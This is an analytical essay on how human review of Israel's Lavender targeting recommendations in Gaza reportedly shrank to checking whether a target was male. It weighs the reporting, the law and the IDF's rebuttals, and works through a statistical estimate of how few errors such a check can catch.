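# How human review of AI targeting recommendations shrinks to one easily checked attribute

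## What a reviewer is supposed to establish before a strike

A military decision-support system is software that ranks or recommends targets, while a human formally decides whether to attack them. The software may draw on satellite images, drone video, social media and mobile phone signals, and it may produce a list of buildings or of people. Armed forces that use such systems say a person reviews each recommendation before anyone fires.

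When the target is a person, the reviewer has to judge whether the law permits an attack on him. That depends on what he does and which organisation he belongs to, which is hard to find out when the reviewer knows him only as a telephone number or a shape on a screen. It is much easier to tell whether he is male or looks old enough to fight. Reporting on Israel's war in Gaza and on US drone campaigns describes reviews that were reduced to checking an easy attribute like these. Much of the evidence consists of leaks, anonymous testimony and official statements that dispute them, so it matters who reported what.

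### From intelligence to strike

The United States publishes its targeting procedure, and NATO's closely resembles it. The US Department of Defense's manual on joint targeting, *JP 3-60* (2018), divides the work into six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment after the attack. Several phases mainly concern forces and weapons, so one person's path through the process is easier to follow in six simpler steps: somebody finds him, identifies him, locates him, estimates how many civilians the strike will kill, approves the strike, and assesses the result.

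Finding him means picking him out of a mass of data, and software is well suited to that. *Deciding under algorithms*, a March 2026 analysis by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), places most current use of these systems "upstream of the use of force", in planning, targeting and the evaluation of attacks. A machine-learning system outputs a probability that someone is participating in the fighting. Andersin explains in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (2025) that such a system may label someone a participant because he shares enough characteristics with people who already carry that label.

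Identifying a man means establishing both his name and his status. Facial recognition can help with the name by comparing his face with stored images and returning a confidence score. Even a perfect match doesn't establish his status, because it proves only that somebody once put his face in a database. The military standard is positive identification, a reasonable certainty that the target is lawful. In a planned operation, this work can come well before the mission. NATO forces follow a quicker sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess) for targets that appear at short notice. In a reservation to NATO's doctrine (NATO, 2016), Italy places positive identification at the "fix" step, which makes identifying the man and attacking him parts of one continuous action.

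Locating a person means knowing where he is when the attack happens. Location is attractive to check because a phone signal or a camera may give a fairly clear yes or no, but confirming where he is provides no evidence that he is a fighter.

The next step is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of how many civilians the strike will kill. In US forces, trained and certified staff normally produce it using a standard method. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that computers do part of this work in some countries. In the US, if the expected harm exceeds a set limit, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. US doctrine also rules out deciding on casualty figures alone. But the estimate covers the people around the target, not the target himself. If the software has wrongly marked a civilian as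 a fighter, the staff will not count him among the expected civilian deaths, and the estimate will slightly understate the harm.

Under US doctrine, the commander approves the draft target list, rejects it, or approves it with changes, after other people have vetted and validated the targets and staff have condensed the thick target folders into briefs. The files they prepare hold four kinds of information: data on the target, an analysis of suitable weapons, the collateral damage estimate, and the probability that the weapon will reach the target. Only the data on the target help establish whether this is the right person. That is unsurprising, because the doctrine covers bridges and airfields as well as people, but it means the commander's approval usually rests on an identification somebody else made. In the case of Lavender, a program that the Israeli military reportedly used to mark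 people in Gaza as suspected fighters, Andersin draws on press interviews to report that intelligence analysts review the recommendations and pass some of them to commanders. The Israeli military says that a commander makes the final decision.

After the strike, somebody assesses what it achieved. The ICRC wants such reviews to also assess whether the software's output was reliable and how the people using it responded.

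### Whom soldiers may attack

The laws of war rest on a distinction between people who fight and people who do not. This is fairly simple to apply in a war between two states, because most members of the armed forces wear a uniform. Soldiers may attack members of the enemy's forces, except medical staff, chaplains and anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Members of an armed group often dress like civilians. In a conflict with such a group, according to the ICRC's casebook, a party may target fighters, but may target civilians only while they are directly participating in hostilities.

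The Geneva Conventions and their protocols do not define direct participation. The ICRC tried to fill this gap with Melzer's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), which followed five meetings with legal experts. The guidance defines a member of an organised armed group as someone with a "continuous combat function", meaning that his standing role is to take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers may attack him for as long as he holds that role, at home as well as in battle. A man who only cooks for the group or keeps its accounts does not meet the definition and remains a civilian.

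A civilian outside the group loses protection by committing a specific act that meets three conditions. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy property that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, and it must be designed to support one side against the other. Preparing for the act and travelling there and back count as part of it. A farmer who goes out one night to plant a bomb by a road is a lawful target on the way there and on the way home. He is protected again the next morning when he is working in his field, though he may still face prosecution.

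This reading is the ICRC's position. It is not legally binding, and the experts at the meetings did not all agree with it. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts it with the approach in the US Defense Department's law of war manual. Much of the wider argument concerns people like the cook, who belong to the group in some sense but do not fight. The reviewer's task is similar under either approach. He needs to know something about the target's role or conduct, not just that the target is a man of a certain age.

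### What to do about doubt

Reviewers will often be unsure whether a target is a civilian. Under article 50(1) of the ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, where there is doubt, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". A similar presumption protects houses and schools. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not a civilian, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.

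Together, these articles put the burden on the attacker to show that the man is a fighter. If the reviewer still has a real doubt after checking, the man counts as a civilian.

The treaty sets no figure for how much doubt is too much, so whoever chooses the score above which a program marks a person has in practice decided how much doubt to tolerate. Andersin explains that in facial recognition, a higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people the system is meant to find, while a lower one does the reverse. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that the standard of civilian protection will drift downward as states "treat probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment". No measurement supports this warning, but the concern is right, because a score can be evidence about a person without settling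 whether the remaining doubt is small enough to justify killing him.

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the protocol, according to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel never signed it. The treaty therefore does not bind either of the two states whose targeting has produced most of the evidence on this subject. It also covers only international conflicts, which include some wars against colonial or racist rule but not most fighting between a state and an armed group. Customary law can still bind the United States and Israel. It consists of rules that states must follow because states in general practise them and accept them as law.

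The ban on attacking civilians who take no direct part in the fighting is customary law. Article 50(1)'s presumption that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt is more contested. The Intercept, a US news outlet, reported in 2015 that Pentagon lawyers had rejected the presumption in their new law of war manual because it might demand more certainty than is possible in war (the Pentagon changed the manual in 2023). Even in 2015, the lawyers ruled out attacks on civilians based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations" about their status. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College who thought the ICRC's guidance on armed groups too strict, had already described article 50(1) as generally deemed to reflect customary law. So a reviewer needs actual evidence against the target on any of these views, though they differ on what happens when the evidence is mixed.

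### Ten names on a list

Suppose software searches the phone records of a town and recommends ten people as fighters. Eight of them are fighters. The ninth drives a taxi and often carries members of the armed group, so his phone moves with theirs. The tenth is a woman using a handset that used to belong to her brother, a fighter. The driver and the woman are wrongly marked persons, or false positives. The precision of the list, the share of recommended people whom the system marked correctly, is eight in ten.

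Now a reviewer listens to a call from each phone and confirms that the speaker is a man. The reviewer is using sex as a proxy, an attribute checked in place of the property that matters because it is easier to verify. A review that consists only of this step is a single-attribute check. It rules out the woman but approves the driver along with the eight fighters.

To avoid a mistaken strike on the driver, the reviewer needs independent evidence, which is information that does not come from the data behind the recommendation. It might come from an informant who knows him, or from video of him dropping off his passengers and driving to the next fare. Rechecking the phone records is unlikely to help, because the software wrongly flagged him based on them and they will look just as incriminating to the reviewer.

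A low error rate also doesn't guarantee high precision. A program that wrongly marks only one civilian in a thousand would mark 100 in a population of 100,000 civilians. If it also marked 300 real fighters, a quarter of the people on its list would be civilians. This is why Andersin insists on considering error rates and population size together.

### Being there, being able to refuse, and having grounds to

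The usual assurance about these systems is that a human remains "in the loop". That can mean that nothing happens until a person presses a key. It can mean that the person can refuse, which requires authority, enough time, and some confidence that a refusal will not count against them. Or it can mean that the person has evidence on which to base a refusal. People who offer this assurance seldom specify which they mean, and a procedure may require a person's approval without providing both the time and the evidence they need to refuse.

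*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) lists several reasons why a person in the loop may be unable to intervene. He may understand the system poorly, be unable to follow every step, be too slow, or be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The paper also gives an example of review that works, in which a security service's software flags an unarmed person as a threat, and the reviewer looks at the video, sees that the person carries no weapon, and takes the matter no further.

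The example is persuasive because a weapon is visible, so the reviewer can look at the footage and see what the software got wrong. Membership of an armed group is rarely visible in that way, and no one can take in a pattern in thousands of phone records at a glance. Wood and Rebera put their hopes in trained judgment and intuition, which may well help, but the reviewer in the taxi driver's case could have excellent judgment and still have no evidence to apply it to.

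The ICRC calls someone who launches an attack solely on a system's output a "human rubber stamp". In 2025 it recommended that developers build systems that show how the inputs led to an output, how much weight each dataset carried and how current the data are, so that users can challenge the output. It also recommended that users check the output against all other intelligence reasonably available and never treat it as the only basis for a legal assessment. These recommendations are preliminary and not binding, but the duty to verify in article 57 supports a similar approach for states that have ratified the protocol.

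## How the review of Lavender's recommendations came down to the target's sex

Until October 2023, an Israeli intelligence officer who wanted approval to kill a man in his home first had to complete a process the military called "incrimination". The officer cross-checked the evidence that the man held a senior position in the military wing of Hamas, the movement that governed Gaza, then found his address and contact details, and finally established when he was at home. Abraham (2024), an Israeli journalist, took this account from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to produce targets. +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call published his investigation, *‘Lavender’*. He names none of the officers and refers to those he quotes most by an initial.

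The military stored approved targets of all kinds in a "target bank". Analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it, as Dwoskin reported in *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (2024), a Washington Post investigation. This process was slow, but the list of people the military meant to kill in their homes held only a few dozen names.

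### Every member becomes a target

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. The Israeli military then decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a "human target", whatever his rank. Until then the term had covered only senior figures, whom the military's legal department allowed it to kill at home even when civilians were present.

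The decision did not in itself lower the standard of proof. Under the ICRC's reading of the law, whether a man can be targeted depends on whether his role is to fight, not on his rank, and A., one of the officers, told Abraham that killing an ordinary Hamas soldier is clearly lawful. But the military now had to establish that role for tens of thousands of people. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, and B., a senior officer who used Lavender, said the military did not know who they were.

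*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes Israel's intelligence there as close to perfect by the standards of modern combat because of near-constant aerial surveillance and decades of archives on Palestinians. It also warns that the quantity of data could cripple the military's ability to use it. An army can hold a great deal of data on a population without anyone having studied a particular man in it.

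### How Lavender scores people

The military used Lavender to pick names from its data. According to Abraham's sources, the system drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scored almost all of them from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

To produce the scores, staff give the software data on people they already believe to be members. The software identifies characteristics those people share, looks for them in everyone else, and gives a high score to anyone who has several. Three people familiar with the systems told The Washington Post that a person's score could rise if he was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often switched addresses or phone numbers, or was named in Hamas files. Switching addresses or phone numbers is weak evidence in a war, because people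 move when their homes are bombed, and one of the officers Abraham interviewed said that Palestinians change phones all the time during the fighting.

Human Rights Watch (2024), in its questions and answers on the Israeli military's digital tools, draws technical detail from a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division. The presentation described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

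The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which only one group in the training data is labelled. The software gets a set of suspected members and a much larger set of unlabelled people, most of them civilians and some of them fighters whom Israel has not discovered. It has to learn what distinguishes the two sets without any examples of confirmed civilians, whereas a spam filter usually learns from both emails marked as spam and emails marked as harmless.

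Human Rights Watch argues that the results depend largely on guesswork. That is too harsh as a judgment of the method in general, because training without confirmed negative examples is reasonable when they are hard to get. But without those examples, the training data can't show how often the software is wrong. To find that out, someone has to investigate a sample of the people it has marked.

There is also testimony that some of Lavender's training examples were mislabelled. A source who worked with the team that trained it told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, and that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, which Hamas ran. The source did not regard either group as militants. If the examples include people who spend the day calling colleagues in a government office, the software treats that calling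 pattern as a sign of membership and gives a higher score to other civilians who share it.

This helps explain the mistakes the officers described. They said Lavender sometimes marked police officers and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Another officer asked whether a man counts as an operative if he helps Hamas without drawing a salary, or if he used to belong and has left. Lawyers argue about these same borderline cases, but for Lavender the choice of training examples decided them in advance.

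Everyone who scores above a threshold that staff choose becomes a potential target. Four of the six officers said that Lavender marked some 37,000 people, most of them junior. B. said that this was the peak and that the number kept changing because officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets. The Israeli military told Abraham that no such kill list exists.

### The check of several hundred names

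For about the first two weeks of the war, officers used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. Then intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected. They concluded that the software had been correct for 90 percent of them, and the military approved its general use. From then on, the officers told Abraham, they treated Lavender's output almost as an order and could adopt its lists without asking why it had marked someone or looking at the raw intelligence.

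Checking a random sample was the right way to measure the precision of the list. With several hundred cases, chance would shift the result by only a few percentage points. But Abraham reports the 90 percent figure by two different standards. In one place it is accuracy in identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas", and in another he reports that the other 10 percent did not belong to the military wing at all. The first standard is looser, because Hamas ran a government as well as an armed force, so a traffic policeman might count as affiliated without being a fighter. If the staff applied the looser standard, fewer than 90 percent of the people on the list were lawful targets.

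The officers also did not say what evidence the staff used. If the staff used the same phone records as the software, they would have tended to agree with it even where it was wrong. Their findings also applied only to the threshold at the time. When officers later lowered it, they added people with weaker scores, and precision would normally have fallen. None of the officers mentioned a second sample.

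They knew that the list contained errors. One told Abraham that they treated mistakes statistically, knowing that the machine was right often enough but not whether it was right about a given man. That is a sensible way to think about a whole list, but it is little help to a reviewer judging one name, because an average doesn't show which tenth of the names is wrong.

Some of the officers defended the approach. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone in the room, himself included, had lost people on 7 October. Another said that a junior militant did not justify the manpower, and that in war there is no time to incriminate every target. B.'s point has some weight, since an angry analyst can judge evidence badly. It supports letting software draw up the list, but it doesn't justify failing to look for evidence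 that a particular name is wrong.

### Twenty seconds and a man's voice

B. said that reviewers at first checked that the machine had not made a mistake, but after finding it right most of the time, they came to rely on it and only checked that the target was a man. He spent about "20 seconds" on each target and handled dozens a day. According to Abraham, B. said it does not take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. If he heard a man, he could approve the strike, subject to an estimate of the civilian deaths. He said that, as a human being, he added nothing beyond a stamp of approval.

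The military assumed that no women serve in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. Either the software had misjudged her, or she was using a phone that it had linked to somebody else. A reviewer who heard a woman's voice could therefore conclude within seconds that the recommendation was wrong.

A reviewer who hears a man's voice learns almost nothing about whether he is a militant, because about half of Gaza's civilians are male. Abraham's sources acknowledged that there was no mechanism for detecting the mistake when Lavender wrongly marked a civilian man.

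If a Hamas fighter gives his phone to someone else, the number still carries the fighter's score. A reviewer who listens only for whether the target is a man or a woman will stop the strike if the fighter gave the phone to his wife, but approve it if he gave it to his brother. B. said that targets often gave their phones to a son, an older brother or just some other man, and that the military would then bomb that man in his house with his family. According to B., these cases made up most of Lavender's mistakes.

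To tell the brother from the fighter, a reviewer would have to identify the speaker, for example by comparing his voice with an earlier recording of the fighter.

B.'s claim that phones caused most of the errors is an impression. He is unlikely to have had a count, because the officers also said that after strikes on junior targets, the military no longer checked whom it had killed. If he is right, the 90 percent figure may have been too high for another reason. The staff who checked the sample could have correctly confirmed that a phone's owner belonged to Hamas, and the owner could have given the phone away the following week.

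The check did not reliably exclude boys either. One source told Abraham that Lavender marked some minors. He said that militants are normally over 17, but that this was not a condition.

### Following the phone home

Once a reviewer had approved a name, officers could add it to a tracking system such as "Where's Daddy?". The military's surveillance data linked people to their family homes. The software tracked thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his house. The officer then marked the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm the details of how it works.

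The officers said they attacked people at home because it was easier to find them there than during military activity. At first they tracked several thousand people, including members of Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank operatives and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. A few weeks later they were tracking everyone Lavender had marked. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people in a day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped.

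The phone problem also affected tracking, because if the fighter's brother had the phone, the system could direct the bomb to the brother's house. Even if the fighter had the phone himself, Human Rights Watch argues that phone location is not accurate enough to establish that a specific person is in a place at a specific time.

In the remaining steps, officers assumed the identification was correct. They chose unguided bombs for junior targets, because precise ones were expensive and scarce, and applied a fixed limit on how many civilians they could kill along with each target. To estimate how many people were in a house, software reduced the number who had lived there before the war by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If half had left, a house where ten people had lived was counted as holding five. Nobody watched the house to check, and one officer told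 Abraham of a strike on a home where several families were hiding without the military's knowledge.

Hours could also pass between the alert and the strike. In one case, an officer understood that the target was at home at eight in the evening, and the air force bombed the house at three in the morning. By then the man had moved to another house with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Three of the officers said they had witnessed a strike on a family home where the target turned out not to be present.

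By the time Abraham published, in April 2024, the military had stopped mass-producing junior targets to bomb in their homes. His sources attributed this partly to American pressure. The bombing had also damaged or destroyed most houses and displaced almost everyone, so the data linking people to homes was much less useful.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told Abraham that its systems are auxiliary tools that help officers with incrimination, and that an analyst must independently examine each target and verify that it is legitimate. It told the Guardian that the system in question is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed fighters whom soldiers may attack.

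The IDF (2024) set out its position at more length in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated in October 2026. According to the IDF, a trained analyst identifies each target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. A person's inclusion in Lavender cannot be the only basis for treating him as a target. The IDF also says that its staff regularly update and verify the data, and that such tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

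In part of its response, the IDF denies that software selects targets autonomously, but Abraham's officers did not claim that it does. They described people approving targets after a very quick check.

The description of Lavender as a database is harder to accept. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one. Yet the head of AI at Unit 8200 had described such a tool in a lecture at Tel Aviv University the year before. Abraham obtained the slides, which show software learning the features of known Hamas members and rating other Palestinians by their similarity to them. The lecturer also said that staff set the threshold and that people make the final decisions. He may have been describing a related tool rather than Lavender, but if his lecture was accurate, the IDF's general denial cannot be right.

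The IDF's account of the analyst's examination relies on its directives, which set out what analysts are supposed to do, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be true if busy reviewers had ignored the rules. But the officers said that the military had approved the shortcut after the sample, which contradicts the IDF's account because checking a target's sex would not meet a requirement to verify that he belongs to an armed group or takes part in hostilities. The IDF could answer the officers directly by publishing how long analysts spent on Lavender's recommendations and how many they rejected. Neither its reply to the Guardian nor its longer statement contains these figures.

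### What other reporting confirms and corrects

Six anonymous officers are fairly few sources for claims this serious, and the 20 seconds, the voice and the passed-on phones all come mainly from one of them, B. The officers had reason to stay anonymous, since it is a crime in Israel to describe military technology without the government's approval. A soldier who spoke to The Washington Post went unnamed for that reason. The Guardian's coverage doesn't add a second set of witnesses, because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper, as the US business magazine Fortune (2024) reported.

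The Washington Post's December 2024 investigation is much better corroboration. It rests on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, many of them also anonymous. They may include some of Abraham's sources, but a reporter from another newspaper interviewed them, and they confirmed both the scoring and the main point about the review. According to one person familiar with the work, at certain times the only corroboration a reviewer needed was that the target was male.

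The qualification "at certain times" is important. Abraham's sources described the male check as the only human supervision before the military bombed the homes of junior suspects, but the Post found that practice varied more. Two people said that the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender, and cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that in some cases poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without any corroboration. The person who described the male check thought that halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but objected that "they sometimes cut all the work".

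The Post does not define "human-derived intelligence". It could mean a report from an informant, or something an analyst found without the algorithm's help. Only an informant's report is clearly independent of the phone data, so even the rule requiring one source may have protected civilians less than it seems to.

The time that reviewers took also varied. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the military's target centre in the early days of the war, and many of the analysts had to vet recommendations from Lavender and from the Gospel, a related program that recommends buildings and other sites. The Post reported that this could take from three minutes to five hours. Even three minutes is nine times the 20 seconds that B. said he needed. The two accounts may concern different units or weeks, or B. may have been timing only the last step. Either way, 20 seconds should not be treated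 as typical of the whole operation. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a commentary for +972, argues that a human signature reveals little when officers approve targets "in seconds". He is right about approvals that fast, but the Post's figures suggest that some took longer.

The Post also described a check that does not appear in Abraham's account. Soldiers obtained real-time photographs of people inside their homes, by a method that the source would not disclose, and used facial recognition to compare them with images of Hamas members in the Lavender database. This could have shown that the brother with the borrowed phone was not the fighter, since their faces would not match. The soldier thought the matches looked accurate, but some of his colleagues worried that nobody was confirming that the people in the photographs were still active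 members. A face match would not reveal that a man had left Hamas or that Lavender had marked a civil defence worker in error.

Senior officers could not easily catch what the reviewers had missed. Former officials told the Post that reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, and one doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew. The IDF called claims that its use of AI endangers lives "off the mark". It said its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate.

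More testimony followed in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Israeli military's acronym for the civilians it expects a strike to kill. According to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026), the film draws on 24 military or intelligence insiders who spoke on condition that the filmmakers protect their identities. As the Chinese journalist Xu (2026) summarises their testimony in *What Did the Israeli Directors Accused of ‘Treason’ Film?*, a program analyses the calling patterns of known Hamas members and picks out similar numbers from tens of thousands of monitored phones, and the military then attacks the owners of those numbers at night. This fits earlier accounts of both the scoring and the strikes on homes.

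The military rejected the testimonies, and Israeli filmmakers released a rebuttal, *NAZA: The Real Story*, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Israeli filmmakers launch counter-documentary to rebut 'NAZA'*. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* reports that almost no one had seen the original film when Israel condemned it, so much of the official anger is little evidence of whether the film is accurate. The film isn't fully independent evidence either, because Abraham directed it with Rachel Szor. Its witnesses are anonymous, so nobody outside the production can tell how many of the 24 had already spoken to him in 2024.

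## How many errors a check of the target's sex can catch

Two figures from Abraham's sources allow a rough estimate of what the male check could achieve. Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, and the staff who checked a sample found it right 90 percent of the time. But the sample dates from about the first two weeks of the war, while the peak may have come later, under a lower threshold. The military also did not strike everyone on the list. Combining the figures can therefore illustrate how such a check works, but not how many people the military killed by mistake.

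### Removing the women from the list

At 90 percent precision, 33,300 of the 37,000 people are fighters and 3,700 are wrongly marked. A reviewer who listens for a man's voice can catch only the errors that involve women. If women make up 10 percent of the 3,700, reviewers remove 370 people and leave 3,330 wrongly marked men on the list, and precision rises from 90 to 90.9 percent. This assumes that reviewers never mishear a voice and that, as the military believed, none of the fighters are women.

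| Share of errors who are women (f) | Women removed | Wrongly marked men left | Precision after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3,700 | 90.0% |
| 10% | 370 | 3,330 | 90.9% |
| 25% | 925 | 2,775 | 92.3% |
| 50% | 1,850 | 1,850 | 94.7% |

None of the officers gave a figure for f. It would be about half if Lavender's mistakes fell equally on men and women, but it was probably much lower because the software looked for people who resembled suspected fighters, nearly all of whom were men. A civilian who shares a fighter's name and nickname is almost always a man too. Nobody has reported whether the data included each person's registered sex. If it did, the software could have discarded most women before a reviewer heard any of them.

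B.'s impression that most mistakes came from phones passed to other men also suggests a low f, below half. But that impression may be skewed, because mistakes that ended in a bombing are easier to remember than women whom reviewers removed in seconds. Another officer mentioned phones going to wives. Ten percent is a guess, but it is more plausible than 50 percent.

### The same result from Bayes' rule

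Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. It gives the same precision as counting people does, and it makes different checks easier to compare. In its odds form:

odds after passing = odds before × (chance that a fighter passes ÷ chance that a wrongly marked person passes)

Forensic scientists call the fraction in brackets a likelihood ratio and calculate it from a test's error rates, as the University of Dundee's *Base rates and error rates* explains. Every fighter passes the male check, so the numerator is 1. Among wrongly marked people, only the men pass, so the denominator is 1 − f. At 90 percent precision, the odds that a marked person is a fighter start at 9 to 1, and passing the check multiplies them by 1/(1 − f).

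If the check can catch 10 percent of the errors (f = 10 percent), the odds that an approved target is correct rise to 10 to 1, from 9 to 1, which is 90.9 percent again. If f is 50 percent, the odds double to 18 to 1, or 94.7 percent. If the software already selects only men, f is zero and the odds stay at 9 to 1, however carefully the reviewer listens.

A second reviewer would not help either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a paper on how people can check a language model's claims, calculates the risk that a false claim survives several rounds of checking by multiplying the risks for each round, given that the claim has passed the earlier ones. If a man wrongly recommended as a target sounded male to the first reviewer, he will sound male to the second, so the second check has practically no chance of catching the error.

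Suppose instead that an analyst looks for independent evidence about each person, catches 80 percent of the errors and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the fighters. Both numbers are invented, since no military has published such figures. A fighter then passes with a probability of 0.95 and a wrongly marked person with a probability of 0.2, so passing multiplies the odds that a person is a fighter by 4.75. This raises the odds to almost 43 to 1 and precision to 97.7 percent. The analyst leaves 740 wrongly marked people on the list, compared with 3,330 after the male check. For the male check to reach the same precision, 79 percent of Lavender's errors would have to be women.

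The analyst's check also removes 1,665 fighters, which any fair comparison has to include. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that without a limit or penalty on false alarms, one could detect every error by rejecting everything. The male check removes no fighters, so it is a small improvement with no offsetting loss.

Losing 1,665 targets would matter more if the military was short of targets than if it was short of aircraft to strike them. C., one of the officers, told Abraham that if an attack did not go ahead, officers moved on to the next target, because there were "another 36,000 waiting". On days like that, wrongly rejecting a fighter made very little difference to the military. But B. described days when they ran out of targets and lowered the threshold.

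### What happens when the threshold drops

Suppose that on those days officers add 10,000 people with weaker scores, and that only 60 percent of them are fighters. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) measures this kind of change with a false positive index, the number of false positives for each true positive. The original list has one wrongly marked person for every nine fighters, while the added group has two for every three.

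A reviewer would see little sign of this. With f at 10 percent, he used to approve 99 of every 100 names, and he approves 96 of every 100 new ones. If he handles 50 names a day, he used to hear a woman every other day and now hears two a day. Somebody at headquarters might notice this fourfold increase if reviewers recorded every rejection. To the reviewer, the machine would still seem nearly always right, even though 3,600 of the 9,600 new names he approves belong to wrongly marked men.

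The warning could also disappear completely if f falls. B. said that when the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to bring up civil defence personnel and police officers. If those people are nearly all men, women will make up a smaller share of the errors than before. If f is 2.5 percent among the newcomers, reviewers would reject 100 of the 10,000, or 1 percent. This is the same rejection rate as for the original list, even though the share of people wrongly marked has risen from 10 percent to 40 percent.

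A reviewer should not treat a high pass rate as evidence that the software is accurate, because the rate depends on how many women are on the list. To find out how many civilians are on the list, the military would have to investigate a fresh sample from it.

### What the sample of several hundred could show

The military did investigate one sample, and its size is the weakest objection to it, although critics sometimes argue that a few hundred cases are too few to justify a list of tens of thousands. With 400 randomly chosen cases and a result of 90 percent, the margin of sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way, so the true figure would probably lie between 87 and 93 percent. On a list of 37,000 people, roughly 2,600 to 4,800 would then be wrongly marked. Staff would have had to check about 3,500 people to narrow the margin to one point, and the more serious problems would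 have remained.

The error rate depends partly on the definition of an "operative". If the staff counted anyone affiliated with Hamas as a correct result, and one in ten of those people worked for its government and did not fight, then 81 percent of the people marked were fighters. About 7,000 people would then have been wrongly marked, nearly twice as many as the official error rate implies. A larger sample would not have corrected this, because the staff would still have used the same definition.

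The staff could also have made mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on people grading AI models' answers, shows how such mistakes distort measured accuracy. The same reasoning applies here, because the share of targets that staff confirm includes civilians they wrongly accept as well as fighters they correctly recognise. Suppose the staff recognised every fighter but also accepted half of the civilians, because they were reading the same phone records as the software. A list with a true precision of 80 percent would then score 90, because half of the remaining 20 percent would pass as fighters. The military could have measured how often its staff made this mistake by giving them some cases where it already knew the answer from another source, and then corrected the figure.

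The sample also did not cover the people whom officers added later by lowering the threshold, and precision could be much lower than the 90 percent average among people who only just make the list. Human Rights Watch recounts that on 13 October 2023 the military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave within 24 hours. Moving often could reportedly raise a person's score, and much of the data behind the sampled scores probably came from before this mass displacement, so the 90 percent figure may not have held in the weeks that followed.

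RUSI found no indication that the IDF had a process for correcting its models while they were in use, and warned that the models could become less accurate without one. The regular data updates the IDF describes do not replace such a process, because up-to-date data can still lead to a wrong conclusion about a person. Checking the results of strikes might have revealed a rising error rate, provided the military did not count dead men as fighters by default.

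The military could easily have fixed all of this by drawing a new sample every time it changed the threshold, and a separate one from the people just above it. Four hundred cases at two hours each take 800 hours, which is little work for an organisation with hundreds of people in its target centre.

### The hours saved

Reviewing all 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 74,000 hours at two hours each. The two-hour figure is an assumption, but it falls within the three minutes to five hours that The Washington Post reported for vetting recommendations. Those two limits would give totals of 1,850 and 185,000 hours.

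The Post reported that roughly 300 soldiers worked in the target centre early in the war. If they split the list evenly, the quick check would take each soldier 41 minutes in total, and the two-hour check would take about 247 hours, or 21 twelve-hour shifts. The soldiers also had other work, including recommendations from the Gospel, so the two-hour check would have taken them more than three weeks, but a few months at most. The war had lasted six months by the time Abraham published.

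The military wanted the targets sooner. In a 2021 book that Abraham quotes, the commander of Unit 8200 described human staff as a "bottleneck" who could never produce enough targets in a day, no matter how many of them there were. Reviewing the entire list at 20 seconds a name would take 206 hours. At two hours a name, the same time would cover only 103 people, which is not far from the few dozen senior figures the military used to have on its list. Much of the increase therefore depended on giving up the old kind of review.

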